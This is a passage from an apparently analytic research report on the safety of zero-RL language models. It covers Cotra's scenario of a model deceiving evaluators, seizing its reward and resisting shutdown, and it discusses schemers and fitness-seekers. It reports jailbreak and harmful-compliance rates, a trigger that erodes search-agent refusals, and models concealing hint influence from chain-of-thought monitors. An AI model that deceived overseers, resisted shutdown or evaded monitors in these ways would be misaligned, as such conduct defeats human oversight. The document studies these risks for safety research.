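Theory therefore gives some reason to expect a zero model to behave much like its base model on harmful requests, but does not guarantee it. It gives no reason to expect the model to become as safe as an instruct model.

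### Whether training on success could produce power-seeking

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra makes the more worrying argument that long training that rewards success favours models that pursue goals, and that such models would have reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. She illustrates this with an imaginary model called Alex.

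Alex first learns to predict data and imitate people. Its developer then trains it with RL on many kinds of task, scored partly by people and partly by automatic measures. Cotra assumes that the developer is racing to build the most powerful model it can, that this training method scales to models able to do advanced research, and that safety work covers only everyday behaviour. She uses these assumptions to work out what would follow without stronger precautions, and does not claim that all of this will happen.

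Alex becomes a skilled planner and understands how its training works. Its human evaluators sometimes make mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have got more reward by hiding evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun.

A consistently honest model would receive less reward than one that behaves well except when deception would increase its reward. Cotra calls the second strategy "playing the training game" and expects training to favour it. Better evaluators would make deception harder, but she thinks they would not remove the incentive unless they caught every case.

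Once developers deploy many copies of Alex and lose track of what they are doing, the surest way for Alex to get a high reward is to take control of the reward. If Alex has some other goal, it still benefits from gaining resources and stopping people from interfering, since it can't pursue any goal after being shut down. Punishing a failed attempt to take control might only teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

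The optimum formula implies that the danger is greatest when the model can trick the checker but cannot solve the problem. Suppose 1% of a model's answers trick the checker and always earn the reward, while 20% of its honest attempts succeed. With β at 0.5, the tricks rise to about 3% of answers. They never exceed 5%, however small β gets, because honest correct answers earn the same reward. But if honest attempts never succeed, only the tricks earn the reward, and their share approaches 100% as β shrinks.

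We cannot tell from the formula whether a model that learns such tricks would come to value reward, or success in general. Cotra expects broad training to produce planning that carries over to new situations. Some people she has spoken to think training might naturally favour honesty or obedience instead. She replies that it would be risky to count on this when dishonesty reliably gets more reward.

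Zero RL on mathematics differs greatly from Alex's training. The model answers one question at a time and a program checks the result, so there is no human evaluator to flatter or mislead. Most of the tasks give the model no practice in gathering resources or carrying out long plans. Cotra's argument would apply more strongly to zero RL on long tasks that use tools, especially if the model could fool the checks. Zero RL also leaves out the everyday safety training that Alex gets.

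Later work takes a less definite view of which motives training would produce. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three kinds of model that could all do equally well in training. "Fitness-seekers" want to do well in training, or want something close to that, such as a high reward. "Schemers" do well to gain influence that serves some other goal. The third kind, which *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls "kludges", has a patchwork of narrower habits, such as flattering users and writing code that only passes the given tests.

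All three earn the same reward, so, as in the tone example, which one training produces depends on what the model was already inclined to learn. One argument for expecting schemers is that far more possible goals would lead to scheming than to fitness-seeking. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. For a zero model, that account would include what the base model learned from its pretraining text.

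Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment in current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. It calls fitness-seekers safer than schemers in many ways, but still a serious concern. This is a judgement about current AI systems in general, not about zero models in particular.

### What would count as evidence for each view

If the preservation argument is right, zero models should refuse about as often as their own base models, so the differences in refusal rates between base models should remain after training. If the rates instead all rose or all fell by a large amount, simple preservation would be wrong.

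A tendency to resist shutdown would support Cotra's argument if it were absent from the base model, grew with longer RL, and appeared in tasks unlike the training problems. It would be stronger evidence if the model resisted when shutdown would stop it finishing a task but accepted shutdown once the task was done, because a model that was only repeating stories about rebellious machines would be less likely to make that distinction. A fall in refusals would not by itself support the argument, since a model can lose its learned refusals without acquiring any goals.

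Researchers could also train three copies of one base model, one with a sound checker, one with a checker that the model can fool, and one with random rewards. If resistance to shutdown grew only with the flawed checker, rewarded cheating would be the likely cause. If it also grew with the sound checker but not with random rewards, that would suggest that training on success itself causes it. Similar changes in all three copies would suggest a side effect of the updates rather than selection for goals.

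## Tests with harmful requests

Few researchers have tested how zero models respond to harmful requests, and DeepSeek has published no such results for R1-Zero. DeepSeek's safety report, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, covers R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the instruct model made from the same base. R1-Zero appears in the supplement's capability tables but in none of its safety tables. Outside testers have also mostly tested R1, the version most people use.

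Two groups have compared zero models with the base models they were trained from. Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and found that training on mathematics slightly raised the rate of harmful replies for the general base model and lowered it for the specialised mathematics model. The other group's newer tests, on Olmo 3, cover more kinds of reward.

### Five zero models from one base

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the Olmo 3 7B base model and all five RL-Zero versions. They used 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests from the industry group MLCommons, and 436 from SORRY-Bench, which has 44 categories of unsafe request. Each model answered each prompt once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answer gave real help with the request. The table shows the percentage of answers it labelled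 unsafe.

| Olmo 3 7B version | What earned the reward in RL | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No RL | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Zero, mathematics | Correct answers | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| Zero, code | Working programs | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| Zero, precise instructions | Meeting checkable requirements | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| Zero, general chat | Another model's grade for quality | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| Zero, mix | All of the above | 20.2 | 25.8 |
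| Instruct, after SFT, DPO and RL | Several kinds of reward | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT, DPO and RL | Several kinds of reward | 7.6 | 15.3 |

The mathematics and code versions are the closest to R1-Zero. Across all 1,636 prompts, the mathematics version gave unsafe answers 38% of the time and the base model 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. The preservation argument in the previous section predicts this similarity. The code version was somewhat safer, with 31% unsafe answers.

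The chat version, which was trained on quality grades, was the least safe, at 58%. If most of its training prompts were ordinary requests, it would have learned that full, direct answers get good grades, and it may have carried that habit over to harmful requests. This result also weakens the earlier suggestion that graded chat made Olmo 3 Think safer during RL. Graded chat might still have helped Think, because Think had already learned to refuse, and a grader can only favour refusals if the model sometimes writes them.

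The version trained to follow precise instructions gave unsafe answers only 13% of the time, about the same as the finished Think model, although its reward did not measure safety. It may refuse more often, or it may write replies that meet the formal requirements but contain little useful content. The judge labelled answers only as safe or unsafe, so the scores don't show which explanation is right.

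The idea that training simply preserves the base model's behaviour therefore fits the mathematics run but not the full set of runs. Five kinds of training, none aimed at safety, led to unsafe response rates between 13% and 58% from the same base model. The prompts and rewards used in a zero run seem to strongly affect behaviour that the developers were not trying to change.

Latif and colleagues gave the base model a raw completion template and the other models their chat templates, so the template may explain part of each difference between the base model and the others. The differences among the zero models are probably more reliable, although their templates may not have been identical either. Random variation in testing was small; when the team tested one Olmo instruct checkpoint twice, its scores differed by less than a point.

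On its page for the newer mathematics version, Ai2 warns that these models, like base models, "can easily be prompted by users to generate harmful and sensitive content". The warning is general and includes no measurements, but it is consistent with the unsafe rates above, which came from plain requests without any jailbreak.

### What the base model starts with

If a mathematics run changes little, a zero model's safety depends mostly on its base. Reported refusal rates for base models vary widely. The three base models in *Base LLMs refuse too* refused 48% of harmful requests on average, and Wang and colleagues found that Olmo 3 refused 56%. In contrast, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, describes base checkpoints as refusing almost nothing and their instruct versions as refusing reliably. It concludes that models acquire safety largely during instruction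 tuning.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The refusal score in the multilingual study appears to come from harmless prompts, which a model should answer. The base checkpoints' frequent harmful or toxic output is stronger evidence for the study's conclusion. A base model can refuse half of the harmful requests in a favourable format and still be far less safe than an instruct model.

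The format matters even for a single base model. Olmo 3 produced harmful content 27% of the time with Wang and colleagues' "User" and "Assistant" labels, and 35% to 39% of the time when Latif and colleagues used the raw template. The two teams also used different requests and judges, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

A developer could train safer behavior into the base model before zero RL. The safety reflections in *Beyond Safe Data*, described in the first section, made jailbreaks much less successful, but those scores come from base models and don't show how much of the benefit would survive zero RL. The Olmo results suggest that this could depend on the reward. A mathematics run might preserve most of the benefit, while a chat run that rewards full answers might undo it. Testing this would require the same zero RL run on two base models, one trained with the safety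 data and one without.

### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

R1's scores show how a well-known reasoning model behaves after a fairly short period of safety training, so they do not measure the effects of zero RL.

DeepSeek's official service adds an external filter. After each turn, the service checks the user's question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 along with a list of safety standards, and V3's review determines whether the service withdraws the reply. Anyone who downloads R1 gets it without this filter.

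The difference is largest on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A higher score means safer behaviour.

| Model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| R1, reasoning and answer | 35.0 | 89.3 |
| R1, reasoning hidden | 58.0 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0 | 96.0 |

Hiding the reasoning reduces the unfiltered gap between R1 and V3 by almost three-quarters. R1 evidently often wrote harmful material in its reasoning and then left it out of the answer. This omission offers little protection to a developer using the open model, because anyone running it can read the reasoning.

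On five other public benchmarks, R1 scored between 94.8 and 97.5, close to other leading models of the time. DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to its compliance with requests for copyrighted song lyrics. But *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) used 200 HarmBench requests from six categories that do not include copyright, and R1 still gave harmful responses to 30% of them, compared with 18% for V3.

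Half of the difference came from requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 responded harmfully to 13 of 28 requests (46.4%) and V3 to 1 (3.6%). The category is small, but the gap is too wide to come from one or two borderline replies. V3 is an instruct model, although the study calls it the "base counterpart" of R1, so the comparison is between two forms of post-training rather than a model before and after RL.

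DeepSeek also wrote its own test, with 1,120 questions in Chinese and English. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe responses to 25.2% and V3 to 17.6%. On questions about illegal behaviour, R1's unsafe rate was 28.9% without the filter, the highest of any model in the table, and 6.6% with it. The claim in DeepSeek's report that R1 does exceptionally well on these questions fits only the filtered rate.

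When DeepSeek combined the questions with jailbreaks drawn from a collection of 2,232 templates, R1's unsafe rate rose to 85.9% and V3's rose to 36.4%. With the filter on, R1's rate was 4.3%, because the service rejected 87.3% of the requests. R1's safety training taught it to refuse many plain requests but did little to help it recognise disguised ones.

R1 was not consistently less safe than V3 in other tests. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge both models' responses. On AirBench, a set of nearly 5,700 prompts based on government and company policies, R1 responded safely 51.6% of the time and V3 38.8%. V3 was safer on a test of code interpreter misuse, at 82.2% compared with 49.6% for R1. Both did badly on requests for help with cyberattacks, with R1 responding safely 7.4% of the time and V3 14.6%.

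In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions, about 8 percentage points more than V3, and neither model produced much harmful text. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested newer versions of both models on 120 harmful prompts, which succeeded at nearly the same rate against R1 (30.0%) and V3 (30.8%). The newer R1 was safer on 96 jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 39.6% of the time against it and 66.7% of the time against V3.

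R1's weaknesses are clearest on technical tasks, such as chemistry and hacking, and in DeepSeek's jailbreak test of the original version. R1 does as well as V3 or better on some broad collections of risky questions, so it is not consistently less safe. The evidence also doesn't show that reinforcement learning made R1 unsafe, since both models had SFT and RL.

Zhou and colleagues' paper mistakenly describes DeepSeek's R1 as the product of RL without SFT, which is true only of R1-Zero. R1-Zero would probably comply with harmful requests more often than R1 because it had none of R1's safety training, but R1's scores can't be used to estimate the difference.

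### Instruct models given more RL

Instruct models have already learned to refuse harmful requests, so they can also be used to test whether RL on harmless tasks weakens those refusals. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), Yang, Padarha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 instruct models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to answer factual questions using a search engine, and rewarded correct answers in the right format.

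On 871 harmful requests, the trained models at first looked about as safe as the instruct models. Qwen's average refusal score was 92.5 out of 100, compared with 91.8 for the instruct model, and Llama's was 97.1, compared with 96.2. The trained Qwen model often turned a harmful request into a harmless search. Asked how to launder money, for example, it searched for the legal consequences of money laundering. The trained Llama model did worse, issuing harmful searches in 57.1% of cases.

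The team then used a simple trigger that made the models search before they began to refuse. The instruct model still made a safe search and stopped, while the trained model made three searches, each for a different step of the laundering process. Across the experiments, the safety score for search queries fell by as much as 69% for Qwen and 70% for Llama relative to the instruct models. The drop occurred with both GRPO and PPO but was larger with GRPO.

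The reward plausibly explains this behaviour. In training, a search that closely matches the question usually finds the answer, while refusing or changing the subject never helps with a factual question, so RL favours direct searches. RL seems to have left the habit of refusing in place and added a competing habit of searching for whatever the user asked about. The trigger lets the model search before it would otherwise refuse.

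Yang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside the models that controlled how safe their searches were. Training gradually moved the models towards the harmful end of this pattern. Adding a penalty for that movement to the reward returned search safety to the instruct model's level within 200 training steps, without reducing accuracy.

The same thing could happen in a zero model trained to use tools, which would start with fewer refusals. The result also shows that testing refusals in ordinary chat is not enough for a model that can act, since Qwen showed no damage from RL on that test.

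*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with matching instruct models on a wider range of behaviour. One test used 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The average toxicity score was 17.7% for the instruct models, 31.4% for models trained with GRPO and similar methods, and 41.9% for models fine-tuned on written reasoning. With an instruction forbidding toxic text, the scores fell to 20.9% for the GRPO models and 13.5% for the instruct models.

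RL thus did less damage than SFT in this test, as in Cho and colleagues' experiments. But the models trained with GRPO, an RL method, had the largest increase in stereotyping. These results are averages over different models, and each reasoning model's training did not necessarily start from the matching instruct model.

Distillation can also make an instruct model less safe, even without any RL. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.3 Instruct had a safety rate of 43.2% on code-interpreter misuse, compared with 70.4% for the original.

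Writing out reasoning before answering can itself make a model's answers less safe. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes and found more unsafe answers with reasoning on at every size. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model, where chance could explain the difference. Zero models learn to reason at length, so some of the difference in safety between a zero model and its base may come from the reasoning itself rather than from a lasting change in what the model tends to refuse.

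Reasoning can lead a model to refuse a harmful request or to comply with it. Zhou and colleagues found that R1 usually refused when its reasoning identified a request as unsafe, and complied when the reasoning never considered safety or concluded that the request was acceptable. Researchers use the term self-jailbreaking for cases where a model's own reasoning, without an attacker's help, justifies complying, for example by assuming that the user has a good motive.

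### Why refusal scores are hard to interpret

A test usually reports how often a model gives a harmful answer. That rate combines three things:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{answers}) \times P(\text{useful} \mid \text{complies}).$$

The first factor is the chance that the model addresses the request, by refusing or complying, instead of repeating the question or writing nonsense. The second is the chance that it complies when it addresses the request. The third is the chance that the result is coherent enough to help.

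Suppose a base model addresses 60% of harmful requests, complies with half of those and refuses the rest, and writes something useful in 60% of the cases where it complies. Its harmful rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 18%. Zero RL then teaches it to answer questions more reliably, so it addresses 95% of the requests and writes something useful in 80% of the cases where it complies. Its harmful rate rises to 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 38%, although it still complies with half of the requests it addresses. Its refusal rate also rises, from 30% to 47.5%. The model would therefore look safer in a paper that reported only refusals and more dangerous in one that reported only harmful answers.

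It therefore helps that Wang and colleagues counted refusals and harmful replies separately. Of the base model's replies that fell into either category, two-thirds were refusals. Comparable counts for a zero model would show whether RL had changed its tendency to comply or only its ability to give a proper answer.

Incoherent text can improve a safety score. Latif and colleagues raised the temperature of one Olmo instruct checkpoint, which makes its choice of tokens more random. At the highest setting, the judge supplied with SORRY-Bench scored none of the harmful requests as fulfilled, down from 15.6% at a normal setting. The rate fell because the output had become incoherent, not because the model had become more careful.

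Missing answers cause a similar problem for models that reason at length. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, finished its reasoning and answered only 765 of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, but that would treat running out of space as a refusal.

High refusal rates can be misleading too. In Kini and colleagues' tests, models fine-tuned on reasoning refused 82.7% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the instruct models. Such a model might do well on a list of dangerous requests because it refuses almost everything. To guard against this, Ettinger and colleagues' Olmo 3 safety tests include 250 harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks, along with 2,000 harmful ones.

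The measured rates also depend on the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, the finished Olmo 3 Instruct model was unsafe on 3.9% of SORRY-Bench prompts, but with SORRY-Bench's own judge, it fulfilled 24.1%. For the zero model trained on chat, the figures were 55.7% and 89.0%. Under both judges, the chat version was the least safe of the five zero models and the precise-instructions version was the safest, so that result is more reliable than any single percentage. Whether the mathematics or the code version was safer depended on the judge.

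Small changes in wording can affect the results even more than the choice of judge. Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles. The instruct version of Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of the requests in their original wording and 91.5% in the most effective style. They did not run this test on the Olmo zero models, so the unsafe rates in the first table may greatly understate what a persistent user could get from them.

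A count of unsafe answers also gives a vague paragraph the same weight as a working plan. Zhou and colleagues therefore took harmful requests that both R1 and V3 had answered unsafely and used two reward models to score how helpful the answers were. R1's answers scored higher. In a simulated phishing test, where a model tries to deceive another model over several messages, neither R1 nor V3 ever refused to attack, but R1 was more persuasive, scoring 3.78 out of 5 compared with V3's 2.58.

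The same concern applies to zero RL, since it is meant to make a model more capable. A zero model could refuse harmful requests as often as its base model and still be more dangerous, because the answers it does give are more likely to work.

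## Whether the written reasoning can be read and monitored

A model that refuses few harmful requests might still be manageable if people, or another model, could read its reasoning and catch problems early. Zero models write long reasoning, often thousands of tokens per answer. But an outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not directly reward reasoning for being readable or truthful.

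Suppose a response to question $x$ consists of a chain of thought $c$ and then a final answer $a$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward after writing a particular chain is

$$V(c) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x, c)\, r(a) = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid x, c).$$

How strongly RL reinforces a chain of thought therefore depends only on its chance of leading to the right answer. Suppose a neat English derivation of the square-root problem succeeds 70% of the time, and a jumble of English, Chinese and abbreviations succeeds 75% of the time. RL then favours the jumble. If both succeed 70% of the time, RL favours neither, and the model's style depends on chance or its existing habits. R1-Zero's format reward doesn't change this, because it depends only on the tags around the reasoning, not on the text between them.

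Some indirect pressure toward readable reasoning remains. The base model learned from text that people wrote for each other, so its reasoning starts out in ordinary language. On hard problems, the model may also need to write out the steps it actually uses to get the answer. A KL penalty might help preserve the original style, though the UK AI Security Institute saw unfaithful reasoning under such a penalty (see the next section).

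### Legible, faithful and monitorable reasoning

Reasoning is legible if a reader can follow it. The reader may be another model, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* defines legibility by whether weaker models can follow a stronger model's reasoning. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect or predict behaviour such as cheating better than chance.

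If someone accidentally leaves the answer to the square-root problem in the prompt, a model might copy it and then write a tidy derivation. The reasoning would be legible but unfaithful, and a monitor looking for copied answers would miss the copying. If the model instead wrote, half in Chinese, that it was using the answer in the prompt, the text would be harder to read, but a monitor that handles both languages would catch the copying.

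*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses two case studies to show that evidence for one of these properties does not establish the others. In one, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal pattern linked to spotting flaws changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. This is modest evidence that the written reasoning had some connection to the computation behind the verdict.

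Yet a jury of three OpenAI models graded that reasoning inaccurately, even though it had the code and a reference answer. It matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case the DeepSeek model claimed, in an explanation that was easy to follow, that null characters inside a string would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this, but human reviewers rejected it because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

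In the other study, a monitor correctly picked out answers that had changed after a hint. But a rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the reasoning may not have helped the monitor. Neither study used a zero model.

RL can also make a model's reasoning inconsistent with its answer. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* describes chess models that were fine-tuned to predict the best move directly and then trained with RL. They played best, but their reasoning was inconsistent with the moves they chose. Models first fine-tuned on sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning stayed faithful. Whether the reasoning was faithful evidently depended on the fine-tuning data. A zero model has no fine-tuning data, so any such influence would have to come from its pretraining text.

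### Mixed languages in R1-Zero

The best-documented problem with R1-Zero's reasoning is that it switches between languages. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* suggests this happens because the base model's pretraining data was mostly Chinese and English, and no reward encouraged the model to stick to one of them.

For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. The team ran RL with and without this reward for about 5,000 steps. Consistency stayed stable with the reward but gradually got worse without it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

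The experiment started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. It therefore shows that RL can erode a tidy style that SFT put in place. It doesn't measure how far R1-Zero drifted, or how much the extra reward would have reduced a zero model's performance. It's also unclear why coding performance fell slightly. Mixing languages may help the model a little, or the extra reward may just compete with the main one.

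Mixed language is also a mild form of illegibility. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from one of its RL-trained models. While working out in English what a program would return, the model added a note in Chinese about avoiding repeated and reversed pairs, such as (2,3) and (3,2). The note makes sense in context, and any monitor that reads Chinese could use it.

### Jose's study and the dispute over it

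In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) tested 14 models and found that R1-Zero, R1 and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters in their reasoning before giving perfectly coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was notably more legible.

R1 answered 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, three times each without the answer choices. GPT-4o scored the reasoning, with higher scores meaning less legible text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78, while models distilled from R1 averaged about 3.3. Among models with the same type of training, larger ones tended to produce less legible reasoning. Harder questions also made the reasoning less legible.

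Jose also tested whether the garbled text helped models answer, by making them use only the reasoning before legibility fell below a threshold. Accuracy dropped by 53%, which suggests that the later text helped. But cutting the reasoning short also leaves models less computation before they answer, so accuracy could fall even if the garbled words themselves were useless. A better test would replace the garbled part with an equally long legible continuation.

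Critics doubted that the models themselves caused the garbling. Jose had used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model produce random-looking text. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran the R1 test with the same code and a different host.

| R1 on the same 100 questions | Jose's host | Second host |
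|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the second host, no response scored above 5. Jose's paper had reported that 29.4% of responses scored above 7, although nostalgebraist could not reproduce that exact figure from the published data.

The accuracy scores matter most because they suggest which host was running R1 properly. Jose's host got 78% of answers wrong on the questions where it had produced the worst text, while the second host got 48% wrong on the same questions. Both apparently used the same level of compression, so compression probably doesn't explain the gap. DeepSeek itself no longer offered R1, so there was no official version to compare against.

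Jose agreed that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. The grader had also marked down some text that was legible but hard to follow. Jose still defended part of the work, arguing that garbled reasoning might help a model somewhat even if clear reasoning would help it more, and that this would still be a problem for monitoring. In a further test with 100 responses to each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness had little correlation overall, though on many individual questions accuracy rose or fell with legibility. Jose also noticed less garbling at low temperature, where the choice of tokens is less random.

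The rerun covered R1 but not R1-Zero. R1-Zero's original score of 4.59 was only slightly higher than R1's, which turned out to be mostly due to a hosting fault, so the 4.59 is weak evidence about how zero models reason. The evidence for language mixing is stronger, because DeepSeek saw it in its own runs.

People also disagree about whether outcome-based RL makes reasoning drift away from ordinary language by default. Much of the dispute concerns o3, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model that often fills its reasoning with out-of-place words such as "vantage", "parted" and "illusions". In nostalgebraist's experience, R1-Zero is more readable than o3, even in o3 samples from before its safety training. Some of o3's text also looks useless. When nostalgebraist asked o3 to work out the meaning of one string of these words, it got stuck and wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times. nostalgebraist sees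 the strangeness as an accident of how OpenAI trained its models.

Other researchers reply that the worst loops are much rarer in the pre-release samples, so safety training probably caused most of them. Those samples already contain the unusual vocabulary, and the researchers think some of it carries meaning that an outside reader would miss. They also object to citing R1 as an example of readable reasoning, because DeepSeek gave it a cold start and a language reward to fix the problems in R1-Zero. Any developer whose models reason in clear English may have trained them to do so. The critics answer that if unseen training can explain every readable model, no observation could count against the theory.

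One way around this problem is to study Zero models with public recipes, since outsiders can check that nobody rewarded readable reasoning. Controlled experiments would also help. Julian H, RohanS and colleagues studied this question in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a fall 2025 project for SPAR, an AI safety research programme. Their reason was that monitoring can be a core part of AI safety only if more capable models remain monitorable.

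### The "uh-oh moment"

Legible reasoning can be hard to interpret too. The Absolute Zero Reasoner is a variant of zero RL in which one model invents and solves programming puzzles, so it needs no human-written problems. At training step 132, a version built on Llama-3.1-8B wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and urged more work on safety.

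The sentence is less alarming in context, because the model had more or less been asked to outsmart the solver. It was inventing a puzzle and had just set itself the task of designing a "ludicrous and convoluted" function that would keep other models guessing. Its instructions called for a program whose output is hard to predict, as an IQ test for a "test subject". The reward also favored puzzles that the solver usually fails. If the solver succeeds on a share $s$ of its attempts, the puzzle earns $1 - s$, or nothing if $s$ is 0 or 1. A puzzle that the solver gets right one time in eight earns 0.875.

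Zhao and colleagues mention several such cases, all from the Llama model, but don't report how often they occur or compare them with the base model's output under the same instructions. The example shows that a zero model can write this kind of sentence, but it is not evidence of a lasting goal, and the model did nothing harmful. For monitoring, the example may be most useful as a warning about false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every sentence like this would often flag a model for doing its task.

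### When RL makes reasoning easier to monitor

RL does not always make reasoning harder to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong and colleagues tracked two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, through 800 steps of RLVR that rewarded only accuracy and format. Both models had already learned long reasoning from examples, so neither run was zero RL.

Most of the tests planted a hint in the question and had another model read the reasoning to judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score multiplies two rates:

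$$\text{score} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR},$$

where TPR is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches and TNR is the share of other answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 70% scores 0.56. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

The table shows gains in this score, averaged over the two models. The early gain is measured from the start of training to the best point in the first 300 steps, and the late gain from that point.

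| Training data | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Picking the best early point somewhat exaggerates the early gains, because random variation alone would produce a positive number. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. Instruction-following data helped even late in training. When the team trained Qwen3-4B on the other data for 600 steps and then on instruction following for 600 more, its peak score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 without the second stage. Higher scores on reasoning tests did not reliably come with better monitorability.

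In a further experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored an average of 0.21 after training on hard mathematics problems, compared with 0.39 after training on easy ones. In another, raising the maximum response length in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered its score from 0.36 to 0.29. R1-Zero was trained with far higher limits, and most of its improvement came on hard problems. If the same pattern held at its scale, its reasoning would be harder to monitor, but results from one very small distilled model are weak evidence for that.

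Reasoning length seems to have a different effect after training. Using 13 evaluations of monitorability, OpenAI found that models are easier to monitor when they think for longer. Longer reasoning gives a monitor more to read, whereas training with a higher length limit may teach a model to ramble.

The improvement may not mean that the answers depend more on the reasoning. In Xiong and colleagues' runs, the more monitorable models attended more to the prompt, and attended less to the reasoning when answering. A model could do well on hint tests by tracking the prompt closely, even if its reasoning had little effect on the answer. To check, the team changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and looked at whether the answer changed to match. The results mostly agreed with the hint tests for Qwen3-4B. For the smaller model, they agreed on mathematics and less consistently elsewhere.

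A zero run could plausibly bring a larger early gain because a base model's reasoning often starts out messy, or a smaller one because a base model hasn't been trained to explain its reasoning. These two models aren't enough evidence to tell which.

### The missing comparison on Olmo 3

After Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, a commenter on the forum LessWrong proposed comparing the monitorability of Olmo 3 RL-Zero with that of Olmo 3 Think. Both models were trained from the same base model, but only Think had SFT and preference training before RL. Over a year later, nobody seems to have published the comparison, though two pieces of work come close.

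OpenAI measured how well models can control their chains of thought, for example when told to reason in a certain way. For the mathematics version of Olmo 3 RL-Zero, this ability fell more than tenfold during RL. OpenAI considers low control a good sign, since a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to hide things from a monitor. The drop is therefore encouraging for zero models, but part of it may have occurred because the Olmo model became worse at following instructions of any kind, an ability that a reward for correct mathematics does nothing to protect. Low control also doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful.

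Arav Dhoot instead tested Olmo 3 at each of the usual stages, from the base model through SFT, preference training and RL. Each version answered 100 multiple-choice questions 20 times each, with a wrong answer planted in the prompt's metadata. The base model followed the wrong hint about one time in ten and hardly ever admitted it, mostly out of incompetence. In 85% of these cases it rambled at great length, often repeating the question, and in others it answered before any reasoning or with none.

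After SFT, the model followed the hint nearly twice as often but concealed its influence in only 43% of those cases, the lowest rate. It often worked out the right answer, noted the mismatch with the hint, and then gave the hinted answer anyway. Preference training raised concealment back above 50%, and the model sometimes altered its arithmetic to reach the hinted answer without mentioning the change. RL then reduced hint-following to its lowest level but had little effect on the concealment rate.

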